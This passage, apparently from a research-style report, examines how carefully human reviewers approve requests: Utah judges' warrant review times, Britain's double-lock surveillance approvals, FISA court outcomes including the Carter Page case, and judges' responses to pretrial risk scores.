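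That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few extreme values can distort a correlation and these data contain some. The researchers removed 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours, but the longest remaining approval took 43 hours, presumably because the judge opened the file and forgot about it.

Their regression does find that longer applications take more time. Among applications of the same type, and controlling for the judge's background, the district and the time of day, 600 more words added about a minute. The median times for different kinds of crime also rise with length. The last column here divides the median length by the median time.

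| Crime in the application | Median words | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drugs (only 31 applications) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Judges therefore seem to spend longer on longer applications, though probably not long enough to read every word. Adults read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Lawyers may read legal papers faster, but 600 words a minute is about as fast as people can scan a page for a particular word. At the average adult's speed, the median affidavit would take just over four minutes to read, and its facts alone would take just under two. A typical judge thus has time to read the facts, but not the whole affidavit.

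A judge may do little harm by skipping the officer's credentials, but the system copies the description of what the police want to search into the warrant, so skipping that description is riskier.

### Easy cases and copies

When the researchers showed early results to judges and lawyers, many replied that the quick approvals were mostly for easy applications. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, for example, often differ only in the names, date and place. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges should prove they are really reading search warrants, critics say* (2019), Judge Todd Shaughnessy said that officers sometimes send as many as 70 affidavits about the same crime scene with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. A judge who has already refused an application may likewise need to read only the correction. The researchers tested each explanation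 by excluding the cases it covered.

| Approved applications included | Number | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29,809 | 2:50 |
| Drink-driving only | 6,256 | 1:58 |
| All except drink-driving | 23,553 | 3:11 |
| All except near-duplicates | 15,967 | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2:53 |

Easy cases take less time, but removing them barely changes the median review time. The researchers also excluded standard wording from the word counts in two ways, by subtracting the 188 words in the general template and, separately, by using a language model to pick out the facts. The correlation between the length of the facts and review time was 0.066, about the same as before.

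The test for near-duplicates removed every affidavit that shared at least 90% of its wording with another, including the first of each batch, which a judge would presumably read properly. Removing only the later copies would have tested Shaughnessy's explanation better.

Shaughnessy had challenged the critics to exclude the drink-driving cases and the copies and see what was left. In the later study, researchers excluded drink-driving cases and resubmissions and counted 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute. Almost half of these had no near-duplicate, which leaves roughly 900, or 3% of all approvals. Judges took a median of 43 seconds to approve each of the 1,863, although these affidavits were about as long as the rest, with a median of 1,008 words.

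Some of the 900 may have another innocent explanation. Shaughnessy said that officers sometimes phone the judge to discuss a case before sending the application, so the judge already knows the details when the timing starts. The researchers understand from judges that this is fairly rare, but the system doesn't record such calls.

### Mistakes in approved warrants

Fast approvals are harmful only if judges approve applications they should have refused. To look for such mistakes, de Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved applications, along with the warrants and the officers' reports of what they found. In their view, most were justified, but several had little or no basis for probable cause. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA samples from the two people in the car, but the affidavit didn't explain what the DNA would prove. In another,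 an officer had traced an illegal video to one person's internet connection and got permission to search everyone who lived in the house.

More often, the problems were missing addresses, bad grammar or confusing sentences, usually because the judge had kept the officer's wording. Most of these warrants still met the legal standard.

The researchers then read 40 of the applications that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search on an application with nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Another spent 39 seconds on an application to search a phone. The officer, or the software, had put the description of the phone in the field meant for a place or person, and the judge let the system copy it into the warrant. The warrant allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, with nothing to show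 whose it was.

The mistake was probably harmless. The affidavit contained only four sentences of facts, so 39 seconds may have been enough to read them, but the judge apparently failed to check the warrant she was signing.

These readings show that flawed applications get through, but the study doesn't give the number of unjustified approvals among the 231 or compare error rates for fast and slow reviews. The people reading the 40 also knew that a judge had approved each within a minute, which may have made them quicker to find fault. A better test would give experts a mixture of fast and slow approvals, along with some refused applications, without showing them the review times.

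The researchers can measure how fast Utah judges decide on warrant applications, but they cannot currently determine how fast judges should decide or how many applications deserved approval. State agencies said they delete refused applications or don't keep them, and the local offices the researchers asked either had no copies or would not share them. There is also no agreed standard for the right decision, since probable cause is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

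### Differences between judges

Most judges had a median time between two and four minutes. Twenty had a median of two minutes or less, including a few with a median of about one minute. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Approval rates also varied within districts: some judges approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%.

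If these judges saw similar applications, they can't all have applied the same standard. But the courts don't assign applications at random. Several officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on call. If officers save their weaker applications for lenient judges, those judges approve more despite seeing worse files, and the figures understate the real difference in strictness. The approval rates are also less certain than the times. The data don't name the judge who refused an application, so the researchers inferred from shift patterns who had probably refused it. They left out two of the eight districts because they couldn't do this there.

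Judges spent about 13 seconds less on each application for every year they had been on the bench. They may have become better at spotting what matters, or less careful because most earlier applications had been fine. Senior judges may also have chosen shifts with simpler applications.

Former defence lawyers approved applications more than two minutes faster than other judges, with other factors held constant. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that these judges may have learned in practice where warrants usually go wrong.

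### The judiciary's objections

The state's courts dispute the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the Utah Judiciary said it had told the researchers about problems with their methods and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that they had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. It added that its own data showed judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

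That average is consistent with a median of three minutes. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine applications and leaves a tenth open for an hour and a half, her average is almost 12 minutes, but her median is still three. The study's average was about nine minutes without the 17 longest reviews and almost 23 minutes with them. The median is the better guide to a typical review because files that judges leave open on the screen inflate the average.

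The statement doesn't specify the inaccuracies, so outsiders can't assess that part of the complaint. The study notes that some judges reported the software logging them out during a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but admit that their version of the data probably wouldn't show it. It is more certain that some recorded times are too long, because the clock keeps running while a judge answers the phone or edits the warrant.

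Court officials had earlier objected to using time as a measure. Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator, said in 2019 that the important question was whether judges had approved warrants without probable cause, and that the courts had seen no evidence that they had. Steven Burton of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers replied that a judge who approves a sound application without reading it is right only by chance.

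A quick decision can be correct, as Drechsel says, but the courts would have seen little evidence of bad approvals even if there were many. His colleague Rick Schwermer had said that defence lawyers can challenge a search once a case reaches court but rarely do, and Blanch had seen two such challenges in six years. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, courts threw out physical evidence in only 0.69%. Even if a warrant is invalid, a court can usually admit the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

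Burton was more worried about people whose homes the police search without finding anything. They are never charged, so no defence lawyer examines the warrant. Judges don't routinely hear about these searches either, so they get little chance to correct their habits.

### Before and after electronic filing

Judges were just as quick when they reviewed warrant applications on paper. In a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues, observers watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. That is almost a minute less than in Utah, even though the judges were dealing with officers in person and knew that someone was watching. The comparison is rough, because the applications were different and some were probably shorter. Still, electronic filing is unlikely to be the main reason for reviews of two or three minutes.

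*On Warrants & Waiting* (Pearl, 2023) argues that having to travel to see a judge discouraged officers from applying with weak evidence. In her view, electronic systems remove that inconvenience, so officers are more likely to submit poor applications and judges are more likely to approve them without careful reading. Pearl would restrict these systems and require the officer and judge to talk in real time. The 1985 times are evidence against the idea that judges used to spend longer on reviews, but they don't show whether officers were more selective about what they submitted. Utah's usable records can't show that either, because they begin nine years after its electronic system did.

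Warrant applications rose from 26.75 a day in 2017 to 36.56 in 2019 and 42.20 in January 2020. The researchers suspect that easier filing contributed. They also mention the growth of digital evidence and new laws that require warrants for it.

However, the study doesn't test whether judges review worse when they are busier. Its data would allow a partial test because judges are on call for fixed periods, so researchers could compare the same judge's review times and refusals in busy and quiet weeks. Fewer refusals in busy weeks would be a warning sign, although more routine applications could also cause the drop.

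The number of warrant applications alone may not explain the judges' haste. The Salt Lake City district received about 15 a day, usually for one on-call judge, although the judge also had other duties and applications sometimes arrived in the middle of the night. Police officers wrote all of these applications, so the Utah figures are evidence about quick approval in general, not about how judges would treat an AI system's drafts.

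### Proposed reforms

In 2019, Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, and the defence lawyers' association proposed making judges show why they approved a warrant. The judge would highlight, copy or write down the part of the affidavit that established probable cause. This would bring the effort of approving a warrant closer to that of refusing one, and it would leave a record that a defence lawyer could challenge. The judge would also have to find the relevant passage, but could still miss a contradiction elsewhere in the file.

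The researchers would rather have more judges, or specialists who review only warrants, than a compulsory minimum review time, because a judge could open the file, do something else until the timer ran out, and then sign. They also suggest that prosecutors or police chiefs check the most serious applications before a judge does, and that panels of magistrates decide requests to enter without knocking. A prosecutor might catch legal mistakes, but she works with the police and would usually know only what the officer chose to tell her.

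They are more hopeful about random audits, in which another judge would review all of a colleague's decisions from a particular hour, or a group that included defence lawyers would later review a sample. Their evidence that audits make people more careful comes mainly from research on tax. Random checks did little good at the veterans' appeals board, but warrant audits might work better if the auditors had no stake in a good score and read the file before seeing the judge's decision.

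A cheaper option is to show judges their own figures. The judges the researchers spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. Blanch put his usual time at five to ten minutes. He may be right, but his estimate can't be checked because the study kept individual judges anonymous. The courts could also tell judges how often the searches they approved found what the police were looking for. A justified search may still find nothing, because probable cause falls well short of certainty. But a judge whose approved searches found nothing far more often than her colleagues' would have a reason to read the next application more carefully.

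## Surveillance approvals in Britain and the United States

A Utah police officer needs only a judge's approval for a search warrant. In Britain, police and intelligence agencies that want to intercept someone's messages or hack a phone usually need two approvals, first from a minister or senior official and then from a judge. This requirement, called the double lock, dates from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

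### How the double lock works

When MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to read a suspect's messages, its officers apply to the Home Secretary and explain why the interception is necessary, for example to protect national security or prevent serious crime. They also have to show that it is proportionate, meaning the likely benefit justifies the intrusion and no less intrusive method would work. The Foreign Secretary decides applications from MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ, which gathers it from communications. When a police force wants to hack a device, its chief constable can issue the warrant.

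The warrant then goes to a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who works part-time for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). The Prime Minister appoints commissioners for three years at a time. In spring 2025, IPCO (2025) announced two new appointments and three reappointments.

The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles of judicial review. Under these principles, courts normally consider whether an official's decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one. Critics of the 2016 Act therefore feared that commissioners would approve anything a sensible minister might have signed. In principle the test is stricter, because the Act requires commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy, and British courts examine decisions that interfere with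 human rights more closely, but the commissioner is still reviewing a decision that someone senior has already made.

A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, which the Act doesn't require for an approval. The agency can then drop the request or submit a better one, or the minister can ask the head of the office, Sir Brian Leveson, to decide, and his decision is final.

In an emergency, surveillance can start as soon as the minister or chief constable issues the warrant. A commissioner must review the warrant within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that nearly one in five of that year's warrants for hacking particular targets were urgent (565 of 3,028), as were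 264 of the 3,058 warrants for interception.

Requiring two approvals does not necessarily make warrants twice as safe. In Skitka's simulator, having a second crew member did not help the students. A minister may sign a warrant more readily if she knows a judge will review it afterwards, and the judge may review it less carefully because a minister has already approved it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with warrants.

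### Thirteen refusals

The table gives the decisions that commissioners made in 2024. It leaves out 658 authorisations for informants to commit crimes, because the agencies only have to notify commissioners of those.

| Type of decision | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of particular targets | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking of particular targets | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
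| Keeping confidential communications between lawyers and clients | 144 | 3 |
| Holding a class of large personal datasets | 90 | 1 |
| Other | 371 | 0 |
| All | 7,215 | 13 |

Commissioners refused about one request in 550. They also asked the applicant questions in 93 cases, and approved most of these after receiving enough information or a revised application. Even if every question counts as an intervention, commissioners visibly intervened in at most about 1.5% of cases.

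An approval rate of 99.8% can't show whether the commissioners are careful, because officials and ministers may have already removed the weak applications, and agencies sometimes ask for advice before they apply. When a new kind of authorisation for personal datasets was about to start in 2024, the intelligence agencies showed IPCO some drafts, and its staff objected to how the agencies had defined the categories. That objection isn't counted among the refusals or, presumably, the 93 questions.

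IPCO also carried out 393 inspections in 2024 as another check, and generally found good compliance. But an inspector who concluded that a warrant should never have been approved would be criticising a commissioner from her own office. The quality reviewers at the veterans' appeals board had a similar conflict of interest. A more convincing test would be to have outside judges review a sample of approved and refused applications without knowing the outcomes.

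The British commissioners seem to have time to read what they review. In October 2024, IPCO cut their number from 15 to 13 and each one's working year from 90 days to 80, which reduced the total from 1,350 days to 1,040. Besides making the decisions in the table, commissioners carried out 3,265 checks in 2024 on people whom agencies had targeted under a data-sharing agreement with the US. If they did only this work, each commissioner would now handle about ten decisions or checks a day instead of eight, with about 45 minutes for each. Their other duties reduce that time, but it is probably still far more than the three minutes typical in Utah. IPCO expects the cut not to affect its service on authorisations.

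### What the commissioners get to see

IPCO has sometimes made agencies put more information in the papers that commissioners review. Ordinary interception collects messages from the day it starts, for up to six months, but under the agreement with the US, an American company might also hand over several years of stored messages. MI5 proposed using its internal systems to record the period it wanted messages from, so that inspectors could look at it later. IPCO disagreed and required every authority to state the period in the commissioners' papers, so that commissioners could judge the intrusion at the start.

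A dispute with the Foreign Office was more serious. During an inspection in November 2023, IPCO learned of assessments that officials had cited in applications for certain operations abroad. It asked for the documents, but the Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, offering only a summary of his conclusions. No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. His successor released them that September, after Leveson made a formal demand. Operations of this kind need only a minister's approval, so no commissioner had approved them on incomplete papers. But the case shows how easily a reviewer can be given a summary instead of the evidence, even when the reviewer has the legal power to see that evidence.

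Commissioners also depend on the agencies' honesty. MI5 gave false evidence to two courts in a case about an informant known as Agent X, and an investigation led by Leveson's deputy found "serious and systemic failures" in its conduct, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The false evidence was not part of a warrant application, but the courts had a better chance of discovering it than a commissioner would, because in court someone was arguing against MI5.

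### 300,000 requests for phone and internet records

IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, but the double lock covered only a small fraction of them. Nearly all the rest were requests for communications data: the who, when, where and how of a communication, but not its content. A detective might ask who owns a phone number, or where a phone was on the night of a murder.

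Trained IPCO staff called authorising individuals decide most of these requests. They are not judges, and no minister is involved. A commissioner's approval is needed only in special cases, such as a request to identify a journalist's source. These staff belonged to a separate organisation, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, until it merged with IPCO in March 2024.

An authorising individual can approve a request, reject it or return it for the applicant to improve.

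| Year | Applications | Returned | Share of decisions returned | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 226,383 | 23,596 | 10.6% | 244 |
| 2021 | 245,272 | 20,244 | 8.3% | 282 |
| 2022 | 270,842 | 21,529 | 8.1% | 100 |
| 2023 | 301,957 | 22,688 | 7.7% | 117 |
| 2024 | 329,098 | 29,129 | 9.1% | 65 |

IPCO reports that applications grew by 31.5% from 2020 to 2024, but the totals in its table imply 45%. It also finds that applications have become more complicated and take longer to assess.

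Only about one in 4,900 decisions in 2024 was a rejection, but staff sent back almost one application in 11. Counting only rejections would miss nearly all the resistance that applicants meet. The returns also seem to concern more than paperwork, since the most common reason in 2024 was that the applicant had not shown the request was necessary, followed by proportionality. Staff gave necessity as a reason 8,320 times, up from 4,471 in 2023. Better records may explain part of that increase, because IPCO changed its software in 2024 to capture the reasons in more detail, and staff recorded more reasons for each returned application.

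From 2020 to 2023 the number of applications grew by a third, while the share returned fell from 10.6% to 7.7%. IPCO attributes the long-term fall to better applications, which is plausible because police forces get feedback on why their applications were returned. But tired reviewers would produce the same pattern by letting through applications they would once have questioned. The share returned rose in 2024 while volume was still growing, which counts a little against fatigue. IPCO suggests that complexity and a wider definition of communications data explain part of that rise, and it cites the number of returns as evidence of consistent scrutiny. If IPCO takes both a fall and a rise as good signs, the return rate can never reveal a problem. IPCO could settle the matter by having today's staff decide a batch of applications from 2020 without knowing the original result.

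Public authorities and phone companies made 1,730 known reportable errors with communications data in 2024, equal to 0.5% of authorisations. Most were simple human slips, such as swapping two digits in a phone number. IPCO investigated nine errors as potentially serious, all cases in which police trying to reach someone in crisis went to the wrong address. Someone judging whether a request is necessary would have little chance of noticing a wrong digit, because the mistyped number looks as plausible as the right one.

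Figures for 2025 appeared in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports 349,097 applications and 316,961 authorisations through IPCO. Applications grew by 6%, less than the 8–9% IPCO had expected, and the share authorised rose from 89% to 91%. IPCO counted four serious errors, compared with none in 2024, but that is too few to suggest a trend.

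### When a quarter of requests are urgent

Police forces mark each communications data request with a priority. IPCO aims to decide Priority 2 requests, the most urgent that its staff handle, within six working hours. It aims to decide Priority 3 requests by the end of the next working day and Priority 4 requests by the end of the sixth working day.

The share of requests marked Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%, or about 6,300 requests that month. The extra urgent requests delayed the routine ones, and inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label.

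This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A detective who marks her request urgent gets an answer sooner, while other people's cases wait longer. As routine requests slow down, her colleagues have more reason to mark theirs urgent too. When every fourth request is marked urgent, the label does little to help reviewers identify the one that could save a life. Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital had a similar problem when their new software interrupted them for every drug interaction, serious or not.

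IPCO raised the problem with the authorities and the National Police Chiefs' Council, and by November the urgent share had dropped to 18%. Between April and November, Priority 2 fell by 7.4 percentage points. Most of the difference moved only one step down, to Priority 3, which rose by 4.6 points, while Priority 4 rose by 2.9. In most of these cases, applicants probably still wanted a quick answer but could wait until the next day.

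The figures show that urgency inflation caused delays, but not whether staff made worse decisions under the six-hour target. IPCO could investigate this by comparing how often staff return urgent and routine requests of the same type, though a low return rate for urgent requests could also mean that reviewers rightly give more leeway when someone is in danger.

The government cut IPCO's budget for 2025/26 by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or longer waits for communications data. It has not proposed spending less time on each request. Patent examiners who got less time per application let more weak ones through, so longer waits are probably safer for the people under surveillance than quicker reviews. IPCO acknowledges that longer waits would be worse for victims of crime because they would slow investigations.

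### Keeping a human in the loop

In late 2024, IPCO began to explore how AI could help with its own work. It promised to "keep a human in the loop" and not to outsource its decisions to AI tools. This means a person will make the final decision, but it doesn't specify how much an AI system may influence it. The Polish counsellors also made the final decisions, and they accepted more than 99% of the computer's profiles. If IPCO used AI to summarise applications, a person would still decide each one, but might never see information that the summary left out.

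IPCO also oversees how public authorities use AI with their surveillance powers. Its inspectors now identify relevant systems using its "Scope of Interest", a statement of what IPCO will examine. This covers tools that help to prepare applications as well as tools that analyse the data afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the campaigning organisation Privacy International, argues that Britain's intelligence agencies are probably already using AI to summarise, translate and profile, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps in protection. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can say little more than that such use is probable.

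A recent mistake at GCHQ shows how evidence can be wrong before anyone applies for a warrant. GCHQ uses communications data to find people it did not previously suspect. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that one unusual internet application made this method unreliable without GCHQ knowing. Innocent people came under suspicion of terrorism, and officers stopped five at ports or airports, copied data from their devices and took their biometrics. Such stops don't need a commissioner's approval. But GCHQ could have made an honest and consistent warrant application on the same evidence, and the commissioner would have had no obvious reason to refuse it.

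### The American court and the rubber-stamp charge

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also approves secret surveillance. Congress created it in 1978, and eleven federal judges take turns sitting there alongside their ordinary work. To monitor a particular person in the United States, the FBI has to show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, such as a spy or a member of a foreign terrorist group. FBI agents prepare the application with Justice Department lawyers, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy has to approve it before it goes to a judge, who normally hears only from the government.

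Between 1979 and 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,000. Critics called the court a rubber stamp, and its judges replied that the figure left out most of their work. The government usually sends a draft about a week before the formal application. The court's staff lawyers look for weaknesses, question the Justice Department and brief the judge, who can indicate that a refusal is likely. The government may then add evidence, narrow its request or withdraw it. Statistics from that period counted only the formal applications that remained after this review.

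In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that its staff had begun counting these changes. Over three months, 24.4% of matters had ended with substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers the court granted. The Administrative Office of the US Courts has published its own annual figures since 2015. The figures for 2018, the year before the court's best-known failure became public, were as follows.

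| Outcome in 2018 | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 985 | 75% |
| Granted with changes | 261 | 20% |
| Denied in part | 42 | 3% |
| Denied in full | 30 | 2% |
| All | 1,318 | 100% |

These numbers largely refute the claim that the judges sign whatever they get. The changes may still have been minor, since a modification might only shorten the surveillance or require the FBI to report back. The numbers also aren't directly comparable with the British refusal rate, because a British commissioner sees a warrant only after a minister or senior official has issued it, and agencies may have fixed or dropped the weakest requests by then.

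### The Carter Page applications

The court's questions can improve an application only if the government answers them truthfully. In October 2016 the FBI got permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. It renewed the surveillance three times in 2017, and a different judge approved each of the four applications.

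In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had earlier told another US agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, which made some of those contacts look less suspicious. It also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, without disclosing that Steele's main source had later given the FBI an account that conflicted with them.

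Before the first application, a Justice Department lawyer asked whether Page had ever worked with the other agency, and an FBI agent gave a misleading answer. Before the last renewal, another FBI employee asked again, and an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source". The FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. In early 2020 the Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked a sufficient basis.

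Like the judge who signed the warrant for Breonna Taylor's home, these judges were working from papers that left out the facts they needed, so inattention was not the main cause. Several layers of review did not help much, because each relied on what the same investigators had passed on.

Horowitz then looked at a sample of 29 other applications. FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a document to support each factual statement. Four of the files were missing, and the 25 applications that his staff could check all had apparent errors or statements without proper support, about 20 each on average. The Justice Department later judged only a few of the errors to be material. Most would therefore probably not have changed a judge's decision, but the judges had been relying on a fact-checking procedure that the FBI often did not follow. Even a perfect file would not have revealed a fact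 in the target's favour that an agent had left out of the application, so the FBI has since required agents to give Justice Department lawyers any information that might weaken the case.

### Opposing advocates

A suspect under secret surveillance can't point out what an application omits, so some reformers want an independent lawyer to do it. In 2015, Congress told the surveillance court to set up a panel of at least five *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), who are outside experts with security clearance. A judge normally has to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, and may appoint one in other cases.

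That rule leaves out most applications to monitor one person, which tend to raise difficult questions of fact but no new questions of law. No outside advocate took part in the Page case. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to extend the advocate's role to more sensitive applications, including those involving political campaigns, religious groups or the press, but the proposal did not become law.

An advocate has one clear advantage over another official reviewer because her job is to find reasons to say no. A tired judge can just approve an application, but an advocate who raises no objections has visibly contributed nothing. She might also object to everything to look useful, and then the judge could learn to ignore her, as doctors do with drug warnings. In the Page case, she would probably have asked about his links to other agencies, but a government lawyer did ask and got a misleading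 answer. To do better, she would have needed access to the FBI's own files, and the FBI has reasons to let as few people as possible know who its sources are.

Giving every application an advocate would also take time and many more cleared lawyers. A less demanding version would assign advocates to a random sample of applications and let them inspect the underlying files. The court would then learn how often applications omit something important, and agents could not predict which of their applications would be examined more closely. In Britain, commissioners can consult IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and technology advisers, but none of them is responsible for arguing for the person under surveillance.

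## Judges who are shown a computer's risk score

The judges who review warrants in Utah, London and Washington mostly read requests that people wrote. In many American bail hearings, judges see a computer's risk score, and they often ignore it.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. The judge may accept a promise to return or demand money bail, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Some courts also use scores at sentencing to estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend.

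Most of these tools are closer to a checklist than to modern AI. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common one, adds up points for nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates but also the defendant's age. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the tools would rank the first as riskier 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

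### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The scoring system it adopted in March 2011 gave defendants up to 24 points. A court officer worked out the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), and decided within a few minutes.

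In June 2011 a new state law required the call to include the risk level. It also recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. It used high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law set no recommendation for them.

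| Defendants | Lenient bail before the law | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 60% | +14.8 |
| 13 points, the top of the moderate range | 18% | +10.1 |
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | +15 |

By these estimates, judges still went against the recommendation in just over half of low- and moderate-risk cases, and for about a quarter of defendants with no points. But lenient decisions rose by half, a big response to advice that judges were free to ignore.

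New information can't explain most of that response. Albright estimates that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% among defendants near the top of the moderate range. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious to any judge.

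Kentucky's legislature chose to recommend lenient bail for defendants who scored below 14 points. A cutoff of about 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges who disagreed with the algorithm's recommendation were therefore often disagreeing with legislators about how much risk to accept.

Judges later drifted back towards their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the early gain was gone by 2016, after further legal changes gave judges more leeway. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that risk scores had done little to reduce incarceration and that judges differed widely in how they used the scores.

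Kentucky's judges also ignored the release recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, Criminal Legal News reports. This resembles the selective use of advice among Dutch citizens judging teachers. Judges in Harris County, Texas, also overrode advice often. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal court found they departed from court staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

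### Virginia's sentences and a trial in Wisconsin

Virginia introduced risk scores for some felony sentences in 2003 and recommended alternatives to prison for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not fall. In an earlier version of the study, they reported longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them rely on the scores more.

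Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted the Virginia judges' departures from the advice, and that Black defendants got longer sentences than the advice implied. Some departures may reflect aims the score didn't measure. For example, a judge may think that a 19-year-old who is likely to reoffend deserves a second chance because of her age. Simulations suggest that always following the advice would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending.

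Both states changed their rules for everyone at once, so other changes could have affected the results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial from 2017 to 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

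The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the printout followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change how often they were too lenient or too harsh, as measured by whether defendants reoffended. The 70% figure alone is weak evidence of deference, because a judge who never saw the printout might have made the same decision in most of those cases.

Because the researchers randomised cases and not judges, the same judge saw the score in some hearings and not in others. She might learn from the printouts which factors mattered and apply that knowledge in hearings without a score too, which would hide part of the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's data to simulate judges who respond to the experiment in different ways, and found that these responses can change the estimated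 effect.

The recommendations may also have been of little use, and judges were sometimes right to ignore them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial to compare the PSA with the judges' unaided decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA alone made more mistakes than the judges did, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it.

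Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias in court. The first conclusion fits Virginia and Wisconsin better than Kentucky, where the initial response was large. The second goes too far, because none of these studies tested whether judges would catch deliberately wrong scores. One study that Albright cites comes closer to such a test. It used calculation mistakes in recommended sentences and found that the sentences judges imposed moved towards the mistaken figures.

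### Why judges override the score

Judges may distrust the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy, including whether a score misrepresents a defendant's risk, affect their use of it at bail hearings. Professional identity may also matter, since assessing defendants is a large part of a judge's job. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research that attributes some of this resistance to the organisations judges work in as well as to their personal opinions.

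A more flattering explanation for overrides is that judges have information the formula doesn't use. A judge may hear that the defendant threatened a witness, or that his employer has offered to drive him to court. If this is why judges override, their decisions should lead to better outcomes than the recommendations would have.

Testing this is hard because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Researchers therefore compare judges who are randomly assigned similar cases but differ in leniency. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and how they behave shows roughly what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

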